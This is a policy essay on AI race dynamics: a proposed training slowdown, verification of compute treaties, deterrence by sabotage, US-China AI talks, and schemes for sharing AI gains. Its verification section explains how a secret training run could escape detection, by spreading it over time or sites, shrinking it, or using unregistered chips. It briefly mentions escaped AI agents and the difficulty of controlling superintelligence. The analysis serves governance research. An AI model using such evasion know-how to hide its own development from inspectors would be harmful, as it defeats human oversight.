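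Governments could remove that obstacle by requiring the slowdown themselves. President Trump showed no interest at first. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and they cite a *New York Times* report, published two days after Amodei's essay, that he thought a smart president was all that was needed to rein in AI. On 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, and NDTV Profit reported that it is not legally enforceable. An external auditor could become useful later. But none of these measures limits the pace of AI development, and without penalties the accord gives a company little reason to believe that its rivals will hold back.

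Amodei published a second essay on the subject on 30 November. He now wanted a federal law because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article). Companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models for biological and cyber dangers and for loss of control, and the regulator could forbid a release. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) also describes a duty to report serious incidents publicly.

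His most specific proposal is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. If a company produced a new generation every four months (an invented figure), a two-month wait would stretch the cycle to six months and cut its output from three generations a year to two. Companies under the law would keep their order, but a foreign rival that was one generation behind and still produced three a year would draw level in twelve months. The wait would therefore give companies more time for safety work, but how much ground they lost would depend almost entirely on which rivals were outside the law.

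OpenAI proposed something different on the same day. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, with each company proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold. That requires an agreed measure of ability. A few days earlier, *AI #196*, by thezvi, had noted that OpenAI was publishing its models' perplexity over time and suggesting it as a measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. It reflects improvements from better algorithms, which a count of computing power misses. However, companies would have to test on the same secret texts and correct for differences in how their models split up words. Perplexity also measures the results of the first stage of training, and reinforcement learning afterwards can make a model much better at long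 tasks without improving its perplexity.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of audits but firms that make many small custom models cannot. Legislators could solve much of this by exempting small developers, though Axios points out that safety advocates worry about those smaller models when people can download and alter them. Sacks has a stronger case about motives. A slower race suits a company near the front, and Anthropic had listed its shares on the Nasdaq eleven days before the second essay, raising $81.3 billion. But the same rules would let a regulator block Anthropic's own releases, which would be strange to seek if the company only wanted to hamper competitors.

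Axios counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after the first essay.

### Restraint by one company and the sharing of safety methods

A company can also slow down without any agreement. In the second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that the company wanted stronger safeguards first, that no incident had caused the delay, and that he would extend it if the company hadn't made enough progress by January. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Anthropic had also moved the training of sensitive models onto isolated computer clusters to make their weights harder to steal.

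Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects continued during the delay and would make up some of the lost time. The delay therefore sets Anthropic back less, but it is also harder for outsiders to interpret. Rivals have to be able to see restraint if it is meant to persuade them to follow, and they can't tell whether Anthropic has given up six weeks or only two, or rule out that it needed the time for some other reason.

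Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in September that AI laboratories were responsible for what their systems did and could slow their research whenever they liked, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 (*貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). He seems to be right about a delay of six weeks. Over longer periods, the race models predict that a careful company will lose its place and a less careful one will be the next to build a dangerous system.

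Sharing safety methods avoids part of this problem, because precautions then slow every team down less. The 2013 model, in which a full set of precautions lowers a team's score by one point, illustrates how much this might matter. If better methods halve that reduction, capability differences count for twice as much relative to precautions, which has the same effect as doubling the maximum capability from 1.5 to 3. For two teams with full enmity, the risk then falls from 25% to zero if they know nothing about capabilities, from 50% to about 15% if each knows only its own, and from 52% to about 30% if everything is public. This requires neither trust between teams nor inspections, because a team that receives a less burdensome method has its own reasons to use it.

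The model assumes that the shared method does not improve capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer, began partly as safety research and then made chatbots far more useful. Sharing such a method could help a trailing competitor catch up, and a narrower gap makes the leader less careful. It seems safest to share tests, descriptions of incidents and ways to secure weights. Methods that also make an AI model more useful need a case-by-case decision.

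Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States pursue both unilateral and cooperative safety work. This is sensible, since the unilateral work takes few resources. But precautions that take fewer resources help only if somebody knows which precautions work, and until then the only useful restraint is not to build the system.

### An agreement that outsiders can check

Limits on AI development would have to bind states, and each state will want to know whether the others are complying. Most proposals for verification rely on measuring computing power, because the largest training runs need a great deal of specialised equipment. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that estimates of its capabilities are imprecise. Chips, however, are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

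A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 160,000 chips 90 days, if each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, they would draw 240 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 200,000 American homes. Hiding the run would mean hiding a very large building with its own substation and cooling plant, and satellites can detect both the construction and the heat.

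The same arithmetic shows how quickly the signs fade.

| Run | Operations | Days | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 5 × 10²⁶ | 90 | 160,000 | 240 MW |
| The same run, spread over a year | 5 × 10²⁶ | 365 | 40,000 | 60 MW |
| A tenth of the size | 5 × 10²⁵ | 90 | 16,000 | 24 MW |
| A tenth of the size, over a year | 5 × 10²⁵ | 365 | 4,000 | 6 MW |

A site that draws 24 megawatts could be an ordinary data centre or a factory, and one that draws 6 megawatts wouldn't attract attention. A developer can also divide the chips among several sites and pass updates between them, which slows training but means that no single site stands out.

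Better algorithms have a similar effect. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a tenth as many in about 27 months. The paper's uncertainty range, 5 to 14 months per halving, means this could take between a year and a half and four years. A fixed limit on computing power therefore permits more capable models every year, and if the limit is repeatedly lowered to prevent this, inspectors have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

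Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accept that consequence in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires owners to register any cluster larger than 16 H100s. On the example's assumptions, a run just over the limit needs only about 320 chips for 90 days and draws half a megawatt, which is too little for satellites to detect. The treaty therefore depends on knowing where almost every advanced chip is, including those bought years before anyone proposed a register.

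#### Declarations and inspections

To count AI chips, each state first declares the serial numbers and locations of those it holds, and manufacturers report what they have sold and to whom. Inspectors then compare these records with what they find.

Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. Suppose a state has registered a million chips and secretly moved 16,000 of them, enough for the run a tenth of the size. If inspectors ask to see 200 serial numbers chosen at random, they have a 1 − 0.984²⁰⁰, or about 96%, chance of picking at least one missing chip. If the state has moved 160,000, 20 serial numbers give about the same chance. This only works for registered chips, so inspectors wouldn't find 16,000 that the state had smuggled in or made in a factory they don't know about.

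Inspectors who find the chips still need to know what they are used for, since a data centre could serve a chatbot by day and train a forbidden model at night. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to check that the recorded steps lead to the saved weights. Another method is to slow the connections between groups of chips, because a large training run has to pass updates among all the groups, while serving customers needs fast links only within a small group.

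Reinforcement learning makes these checks harder because the model spends much of that training producing answers, which looks like ordinary use. Inspectors also learn little about experiments on a few hundred chips, ideas researchers carry in their heads, or military sites that a state refuses to open. A state that has stolen another's weights may not need a large training run.

#### How ready the methods are

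*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify compliance this way, with enough overlap that verification would still work if one layer failed, but that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against a determined opponent. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) finds that, with further research, many kinds of agreement could feasibly be verified even between states that deeply distrust each other.

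Ways of verifying a treaty would take very different amounts of time to put in place. Interviews and whistleblower schemes could begin as soon as governments agreed to them. Monitoring devices can be added to existing chips, but somebody has to design them to reveal a training run without revealing the model, and each side has to believe the other hasn't tampered with them. Security features inside chips need a new chip design, and then the old chips have to wear out. A government that wants the option of a treaty would have to pay for this work years before it knows whether it wants one.

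Verification can deter cheating without catching every violation. A party to an agreement will cheat only if it expects to escape notice for the whole length of the project and to gain enough to justify the risk. The gain depends on the agreement. If states have agreed only to slow down, lawful models keep improving, and a small secret project will probably fall behind them. Under a complete halt, lawful models stop improving, so a secret project with a few thousand chips and better algorithms can eventually overtake them. The strictest agreements therefore need the best verification, and in that sense are the furthest from being ready.

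Verification can also make things worse if the agreement collapses. Inspectors tell each side how close the other is, and in the race models, closely matched rivals who know they are close take fewer precautions when skill and haste decide the winner more than luck does. Designers can reduce the problem by having inspectors report only whether a party has broken a limit, but this is less reassuring to a government that wants to know how far below the limit its rival is.

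### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states can restrain each other without an agreement. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, and since every state expects this, none should try. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already exists. The threats range from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, bombing data centres.

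Such threats remove the reward for racing but do not change the number of teams, and they are unlikely to reduce hostility between the teams. They require much the same verification as a treaty, except that spies carry it out. A state must find out that a rival's project is close to success while there is still time to act.

Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to deterrence by sabotage, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that a rival's progress may be hard to observe. Chips and data centres are visible, but a breakthrough in algorithms may not be. The comparison with nuclear weapons fails here because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and retaliation follows it, whereas a state that relies on sabotage has to strike first, based on a forecast of a rival's research. It will have attacked a civilian industry for nothing if it strikes too early, and may be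 too late if it waits for certainty.

Suppose a state has an 80% chance of noticing a rival's decisive project in time, and its sabotage works in 70% of the cases where it notices. It would then stop the project 56% of the time, leaving the rival a 44% chance of getting through. Those odds would deter a cautious government, but they may not deter one that believes whoever wins will win everything, which is the kind of government the threat of sabotage is meant to restrain.

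A company that expects sabotage will also spread its work over more sites, put some of them underground and tell outsiders less, which undermines both the deterrent and any future inspections. Rendall and colleagues add that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival's secret cyberattacks had already compromised its systems, so both sides might go to war expecting to win.

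Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended deterrence against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). An imperfect deterrent may still be better than an open race or a treaty that nobody signs. The original strategy also included measures to make sabotage less likely to lead to war, such as telling rivals in advance what would provoke an attack and building data centres far from cities. These precautions are reasonable, and they require governments to talk to each other. Governments that are already talking might as well discuss inspections too, since a state that can visit a data centre has less need to guess what is inside it.

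Sabotage also does not stop a project that rivals fail to recognise as dangerous, or one that several states pursue at the same careful speed. In November 2026 Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Deterrence between states does not address that worry, because it only determines which state may go first.

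### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During US-China trade talks in New York on 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports. China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first dialogue on AI within the trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Bessent said he wanted the two sides to agree on how to deal with the main dangers, including runaway agents and non-state groups.

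After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House, which calls AI "super intelligence", promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026".

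On 10 November Bessent said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

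Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear from public accounts whether officials also held a formal session of the dialogue. The only specific result anyone has announced came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency Xinhua for a vaguer version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

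A promise to keep people involved in military decisions covers how armies use AI. It doesn't limit what anybody may train, so it doesn't slow the race to superintelligence. Bessent said in an interview that the United States was ahead in the race and "must stay ahead", and that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate regulation, but he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

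An incident channel is still worth having. It could stop one government from mistaking an accident, such as an escaped AI agent, for an attack. It could also get governments used to exchanging technical facts, which they would have to do much more of under inspections. But a channel relies on each side to report its own failures, and a government in a race has reasons to hide them.

American chip policy makes a later agreement both easier and harder to verify. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The restrictions leave fewer chips to count in China, but they also give China more reason to make its own. Bessent said that China was ordering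 few of Nvidia's H200s because it was building up its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was probably many years behind. When China catches up, sales records from foreign manufacturers will be much less useful for working out how many chips it has.

After the summit, Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would be a modest step, since neither side would have to stop training and both already test models in some form. But each government would want proof that the other's developers had run the tests.

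## Designing ways to share the gains from AI

Most people live on what they earn from work, and most governments raise much of their revenue by taxing those earnings. If AI systems do more of the work, a larger share of income will go to the people who own the models, chips and data centres. Slowing a race would give everyone longer to prepare, but it wouldn't change who receives that income.

Suppose an accountancy firm employs 100 people at $80,000 each and replaces 60 of them with an AI service that costs $1 million a year. Its wage bill falls by $4.8 million a year. The AI company receives $1 million of that and passes part of it on to data-centre owners and chipmakers. The other $3.8 million becomes profit for the firm or lower prices for its clients. If many AI companies sell equally good models and many accountancy firms compete for clients, the clients will get most of the gain. If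 one AI company has a model that nobody can match, it can charge nearly $4.8 million and keep most of the gain. How far AI concentrates income depends on competition as well as on the number of jobs it replaces.

Tax revenue is likely to shrink along with wages. In the 2025 financial year, the US federal government got about half of its revenue from individual income tax, a third from payroll taxes and less than a tenth from corporate income tax. Most individual income tax falls on pay, though some falls on dividends and capital gains. In a hypothetical country where workers receive 60% of output and pay 30% of that in tax, while owners of capital receive 40% and pay 15%, the government collects 24% of output. If the workers' share drops to 40%, the government collects 21%, at a time when more people need help. Output would have to grow by about 14% for the government to collect as much as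 before.

Raising the tax on wages doesn't solve the revenue problem created when income shifts from labour to capital. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate the most that a government could collect from labour as a share of output. In their model, this maximum is (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when tax reduces their take-home pay. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when capital receives 40% of income, 33% when it receives 60%, and under 10% when it receives 90%, even with pay taxed at 95% in the last case. Real governments collect far less than these maximums, so the formula is little help in planning the next few budgets.

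### Whether the shift has begun

The labour share is the percentage of output that workers receive in pay and benefits. In the American nonfarm business sector, it fell from 63.9% in early 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*, 2026) to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026).

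Quarterly estimates of the labor share are less reliable than the headlines suggest. In August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the second-quarter share at 52.9%, below the supposed record low that followed. The bureau has since revised its data, and the index in *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, implies about 53.4% for that quarter. An error of half a point is as large as many of the quarterly changes that people report, but small beside the fall of almost eleven points since 2000.

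By another measure, which covers the whole economy, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 may be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reported that corporate profits reached a record share.

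Most of the fall in the American labour share came before AI could have caused it. *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay* (2026) cites the economist Loukas Karabarbounis, who found that the share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression in 2022. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions and factory jobs moving abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause. The share is now 52.8%, compared with an average of about 55.6% for the 2020s so far, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* (2026), so at most two or three points of the decline are recent enough for AI to explain.

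Even the recent part needn't mean that machines have replaced workers. When companies spend heavily on data centres, chipmakers earn more and the profit share rises, whether or not the chips replace anyone. Depreciation also makes the figures harder to interpret. The economist Ray Perryman writes in Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026) that nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income goes on replacing worn-out equipment, and computers wear out quickly. About another 10 cents goes on taxes. After allowing for both, he finds that profits, interest and rents rose from about 17% of net income in 2000 to 22.6%. That is a real shift towards owners, but much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

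The job market is similarly hard to interpret. American employers added 2 million jobs in 2024 and 584,000 in 2025, but UA.News also cites an estimate that the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025. Layoffs barely changed in September. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation and output per hour rose 2.1%, so workers' pay was still growing, but about half as fast as their productivity.

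I put little weight on the labour share as evidence of automation so far. A better test would compare industries that adopted AI early with similar ones that didn't, and leave out the profits of companies that sell the equipment.

### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | Who pays | Who receives | When to set it up | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on spending | Everyone who buys things | Whoever the government chooses | Any time | Evasion; wealth that owners never spend |
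| Tax on unusually high profits | Owners of dominant firms | The same | Before the profits move abroad | Mistaking a lucky bet for monopoly profit |
| Tax on computing power | Owners of chips, then their customers | The same | Any time | Less investment; data centres go elsewhere |
| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers, or firms that give shares | Citizens, through dividends or services | Before share prices rise | Politicians divert the income |
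| Cash transfers | Taxpayers | Everyone, or people in need | Quickly, once there is money | Nothing secures the funding |
| Free or cheap AI | The provider or a government | People with a device and a connection | At once | The provider changes its terms |
| Windfall clause | Shareholders of firms that sign | Potentially anyone in the world | Before anybody knows who will win | Firms refuse, renegotiate or stay below the threshold |

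Some ways of sharing the gains from AI raise money, and others only spend it. A cash transfer needs a tax or a fund to finance it, and a tax doesn't share any gains until someone decides how to use the revenue.

#### Taxes

Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving towards taxes on spending as wages shrink. A constant tax on spending applies to money from every source and gives people no reason to change when they spend. In their model, a 25% tax on purchases has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. They calculate that the rate would have to be about 37.5% to replace all current American taxes.

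The poor spend most of their income, so the tax helps them only if the government returns the money. In a country of two people, one of whom spends $20,000 a year before tax and the other $200,000, a 25% tax would make them pay $5,000 and $50,000. If the government split the total equally, each would get back $27,500, leaving the poorer person $22,500 ahead.

My main doubt about this proposal to tax spending is political. An owner who reinvests nearly everything pays very little tax for decades while controlling a growing fortune. The tax can equalise what people consume and still leave a few of them with enormous influence, which is a large part of why people worry about concentrated wealth.

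A tax on profits would address that more directly. Economists distinguish a normal return, the minimum needed to persuade someone to invest, from a rent, which is anything above that minimum. Taxing a normal return discourages investment, but taxing a rent doesn't, because the investor would have invested without it. If a few AI companies come to dominate their market, they may earn very large rents.

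Identifying a rent is hard when success is uncertain. Suppose ten investors each put $1 billion into a different AI laboratory. Nine lose everything and one gets back $12 billion. The winner's $11 billion profit looks like a rent, but the ten together made only $2 billion. A 50% tax on the winner's profit would take $5.5 billion, leaving the group with a $3.5 billion loss. The tax is harmless only if the government also compensates the losers, which would be unpopular with voters.

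Korinek and Lockwood are sceptical of taxes on computing power and robots, at least while people are still the main consumers, because such taxes discourage useful investment. They prefer to tax AI services when a consumer buys them, for instance with a tax on tokens (the fragments of text by which developers measure and price a model's use) that exempts businesses. However, their analysis leaves out the use of taxes to reduce AI's dangers. Someone who wants AI to advance more slowly will see the lost investment as a benefit, and a tax on chips would also give the government a reason to track them.

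They suggest that AI systems might later own most capital and reinvest their earnings, so that little reaches people. Governments would then have to tax that capital directly. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. If people are less willing to shift consumption over time and capital earns 20% a year, the best tax rate rises to about 11%. These figures depend on many assumptions about an unfamiliar economy, so finance ministries should not use them yet.

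In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) tell legislators more simply that the main burden of taxation will have to move away from labour. They disclose that Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though Anthropic had no say in the paper. The recommendation to spare chips from tax suits AI companies, but it also follows from standard tax theory.

Governments can introduce most taxes after the gains appear, but they may be slow to do so. Weinzierl's *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025) lists the welfare state, the modern income tax and value added tax among the innovations that followed a major economic change, "sometimes belatedly". A delay would matter more with AI if the winners became rich enough in the meantime to block the tax.

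#### Public wealth funds and the Alaskan example

A public wealth fund owns shares or other assets on behalf of citizens. If AI companies prosper, the fund grows without any new law, and if AI disappoints, the fund has cost relatively little. Korinek and Lockwood therefore treat funds as insurance against a fall in revenue from wages. But a fund that buys AI shares at the market price has already paid for the gains that investors expect. It protects citizens if AI companies do better than expected, whereas shares that a company gives away make citizens richer from the start.

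In 1976, Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to save at least a quarter of the royalties from oil and other minerals in a public fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mixture of other states that had similar trends before the dividend, and found no fall in employment and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work. One plausible reason is that residents spend the dividend locally, which creates jobs and offsets any wish to work less.

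Alaska's constitution protects the Permanent Fund's capital but not the dividend paid to residents. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, when the fund held more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 for each resident. Most of what the state draws from the fund now pays for public services. That may be a good use of the money, but public ownership of the fund didn't determine who would benefit from it.

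Copying the scheme nationally, with a fund of the same size per person, would take about $37 trillion. Paying 265 million adults $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. At a 4% payout, that would require a fund of about $80 trillion, more than all listed American companies were worth at the start of 2026. A national fund could pay a useful supplement soon, but it could pay a living income only after AI had made the economy much larger.

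#### Cash and cheap access

The best American evidence on larger payments comes from OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 similar people $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payments reduced labour market participation by 2 percentage points and work by about 1.3 hours a week. They also reduced recipients' other income by about $1,500 a year, or 13 cents for each extra dollar received. Recipients spent more on food, rent and transport. They also reported less stress at first, but this faded after the first year.

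The fall in work is a real drawback for today's welfare policy. It would matter less in an economy where AI does most of the work, because a person working fewer hours would reduce output very little. But the trial cannot show what happens when a whole town loses its employers at once, or when recipients expect the payments to last for life. It also didn't test the hardest part, winning votes for a tax, because a donor funded it.

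Giving people free access to AI is the quickest way to share its gains and the cheapest for a company. In November 2025, OpenAI began offering users in India a free year of its cheapest paid plan. Free access can give a student a good tutor and a small business help that it couldn't afford to hire. But it doesn't replace lost wages, and companies commonly use it to win customers before raising prices. A government that wants the benefit to last would have to buy access on long contracts or run a service itself.

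### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a company's advance promise to share extremely large profits, so it needs a threshold for what counts as extremely large. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) sets this threshold as a percentage of gross world product. In its illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on the part above 10%.

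Nvidia, which designs most of the chips for advanced AI, earned about $120 billion after tax in the financial year ending in January 2026. World output was about $117 trillion in 2025, so the first threshold is $117 billion. Nvidia would owe 1% of the $3 billion above that threshold.

| Annual profit | Amount owed | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $120 billion (Nvidia, financial year 2026) | about $30 million | 0.03% |
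| $240 billion (twice as much) | $1.2 billion | 0.5% |
| $1.17 trillion (1% of world output) | $10.5 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.1 trillion (as much as the whole Fortune 500 in 2025) | $197 billion | 9.4% |

If the estimate of world output were slightly higher, Nvidia would owe nothing. The clause is meant for a future in which one company earns more than any company ever has, and it would do almost nothing for workers who lose their jobs before then.

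O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion a year. That is about $700 each for the nearly 700 million people who now live in extreme poverty, or about $60 each if it is divided equally among all eight billion people. The paper mostly leaves open who would receive the money, a choice that changes a poor person's share more than tenfold.

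The schedule has a serious weakness, because its thresholds apply to each company separately. If ten companies shared the same $5 trillion equally, each would owe 1% of $232 billion, and the total would fall from $488 billion to about $23 billion. This could happen without any cheating if a chipmaker, a cloud company and several developers each took part of the gain. A better version would base the rate on the whole industry's combined profits, though firms would then owe money because of their competitors' success.

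Profit is also a poor measure of the growing power of a company that reinvests everything. A developer that spends all its revenue on new data centres reports little profit and owes nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that companies might use accounting tricks or loopholes, but hope careful drafting will prevent most of them.

The paper argues that companies would sign because signing early costs little. If the company in the example has a 1% chance of such profits by 2060, the paper estimates the expected cost at about $650 million in today's terms, around 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. (Discounting at exactly 10% over 41 years gives about $980 million, so the paper seems to have used a slightly higher rate.) The low expected cost also supports the legal argument for signing. American courts let directors give to charity if the gift plausibly serves the company,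 and they judge the decision by what the directors knew at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare signing to Facebook's 2005 grant of share options to Mark Zuckerberg, which was reasonable then and eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion.

Both arguments weaken as the windfall gets closer. If the same company thinks it has a 10% chance of a windfall and only ten years to wait, the expected cost is about $190 billion. No board would treat that as ordinary philanthropy, and a shareholder might well sue. This illustrates Dafoe's point that people share more readily before they know who will be rich.

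OpenAI's history is the closest thing to a test. In 2019 it capped the returns of its first outside investors at 100 times their money and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025, when investors valued the company at about $500 billion, enough for the cap to matter, it replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company, worth some $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold. The nonprofit has this stake whether or not there is a windfall. But if OpenAI ever earned profits on the scale the cap was meant for, the nonprofit would receive far less than the original promise implied.

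People often object that governments should tax the windfall instead. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that a tax may be better overall, and suggest releasing a company from the clause if the combined burden of clause and tax becomes too heavy. They argue for the clause because it needs the consent of a few companies rather than a majority of voters, and because the money can go to other countries. American taxpayers are unlikely to vote to send a large share of AI revenue to Nigeria, but a company may promise to do so before the revenue exists.

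### What companies and governments have proposed

In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of policy ideas for different degrees of economic disruption. It included national wealth funds with stakes in AI and taxes on tokens and computing power, though the company did not endorse all of the ideas. In *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and a shift of taxation from labour towards capital.

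A company risks little by supporting a tax that no legislature is about to pass. A public fund also suits AI companies better than most taxes would, because it buys their shares. Once millions of voters receive dividends from OpenAI or Anthropic, a regulator that delays a model's release reduces those voters' income. Alaskans have a similar interest in oil. A fund that held the entire stock market would weaken this conflict of interest, since citizens would own the companies that lose money because of AI as well as those that profit from it.

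The US government has already bought stakes in technology companies, including almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025. It paid mostly by converting grants it had already promised. The purpose was to keep chip production in America, and citizens receive no dividends from the stake. The tax law of July 2025 is closer to what Korinek and Lockwood call universal basic capital, in which everyone owns some shares. It gives $1,000 to each American child born from 2025 to 2028 and invests the money in a stock-market fund. If the fund grows at 5% a year above inflation, that becomes about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. The law shows that a government can set up universal ownership quickly, but the amounts would have to be many times larger to replace any wages.

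### Sharing between countries

Domestic taxes and funds mainly help the citizens of countries that have AI companies to tax or own. Kenya can tax the AI services that Kenyans buy, but its consumers will bear much of that tax, and the profits stay in California. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things a leading country could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the proceeds from AI.

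Sharing the proceeds of AI doesn't spread dangerous capabilities, and recipients can spend the money on whatever they need most. But it requires somebody to give the money away every year when no court or army can force them to. Access to AI systems is easier to give, and companies already offer their chatbots in most countries, but people without electricity, a device or a connection get nothing from it. Sharing resources such as chips, data and training lets a country build systems in its own languages and depend less on other countries. However, it conflicts with export controls, and each country that receives a large number of chips is another place where inspectors would have to count them.

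People want to share the gains from AI for different reasons, which affect what they should share. Someone who cares about poverty should usually prefer money or basic digital infrastructure. Someone who cares about national independence will want chips and skills, since a country that rents its AI can suddenly lose access to it. Leading states may want allies and customers. Dennis and colleagues report that officials in the Trump administration have argued for promoting American AI abroad to limit the influence of rivals. Sharing for that reason may stop when the rivalry ends.

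#### Sharing as a reason to accept limits

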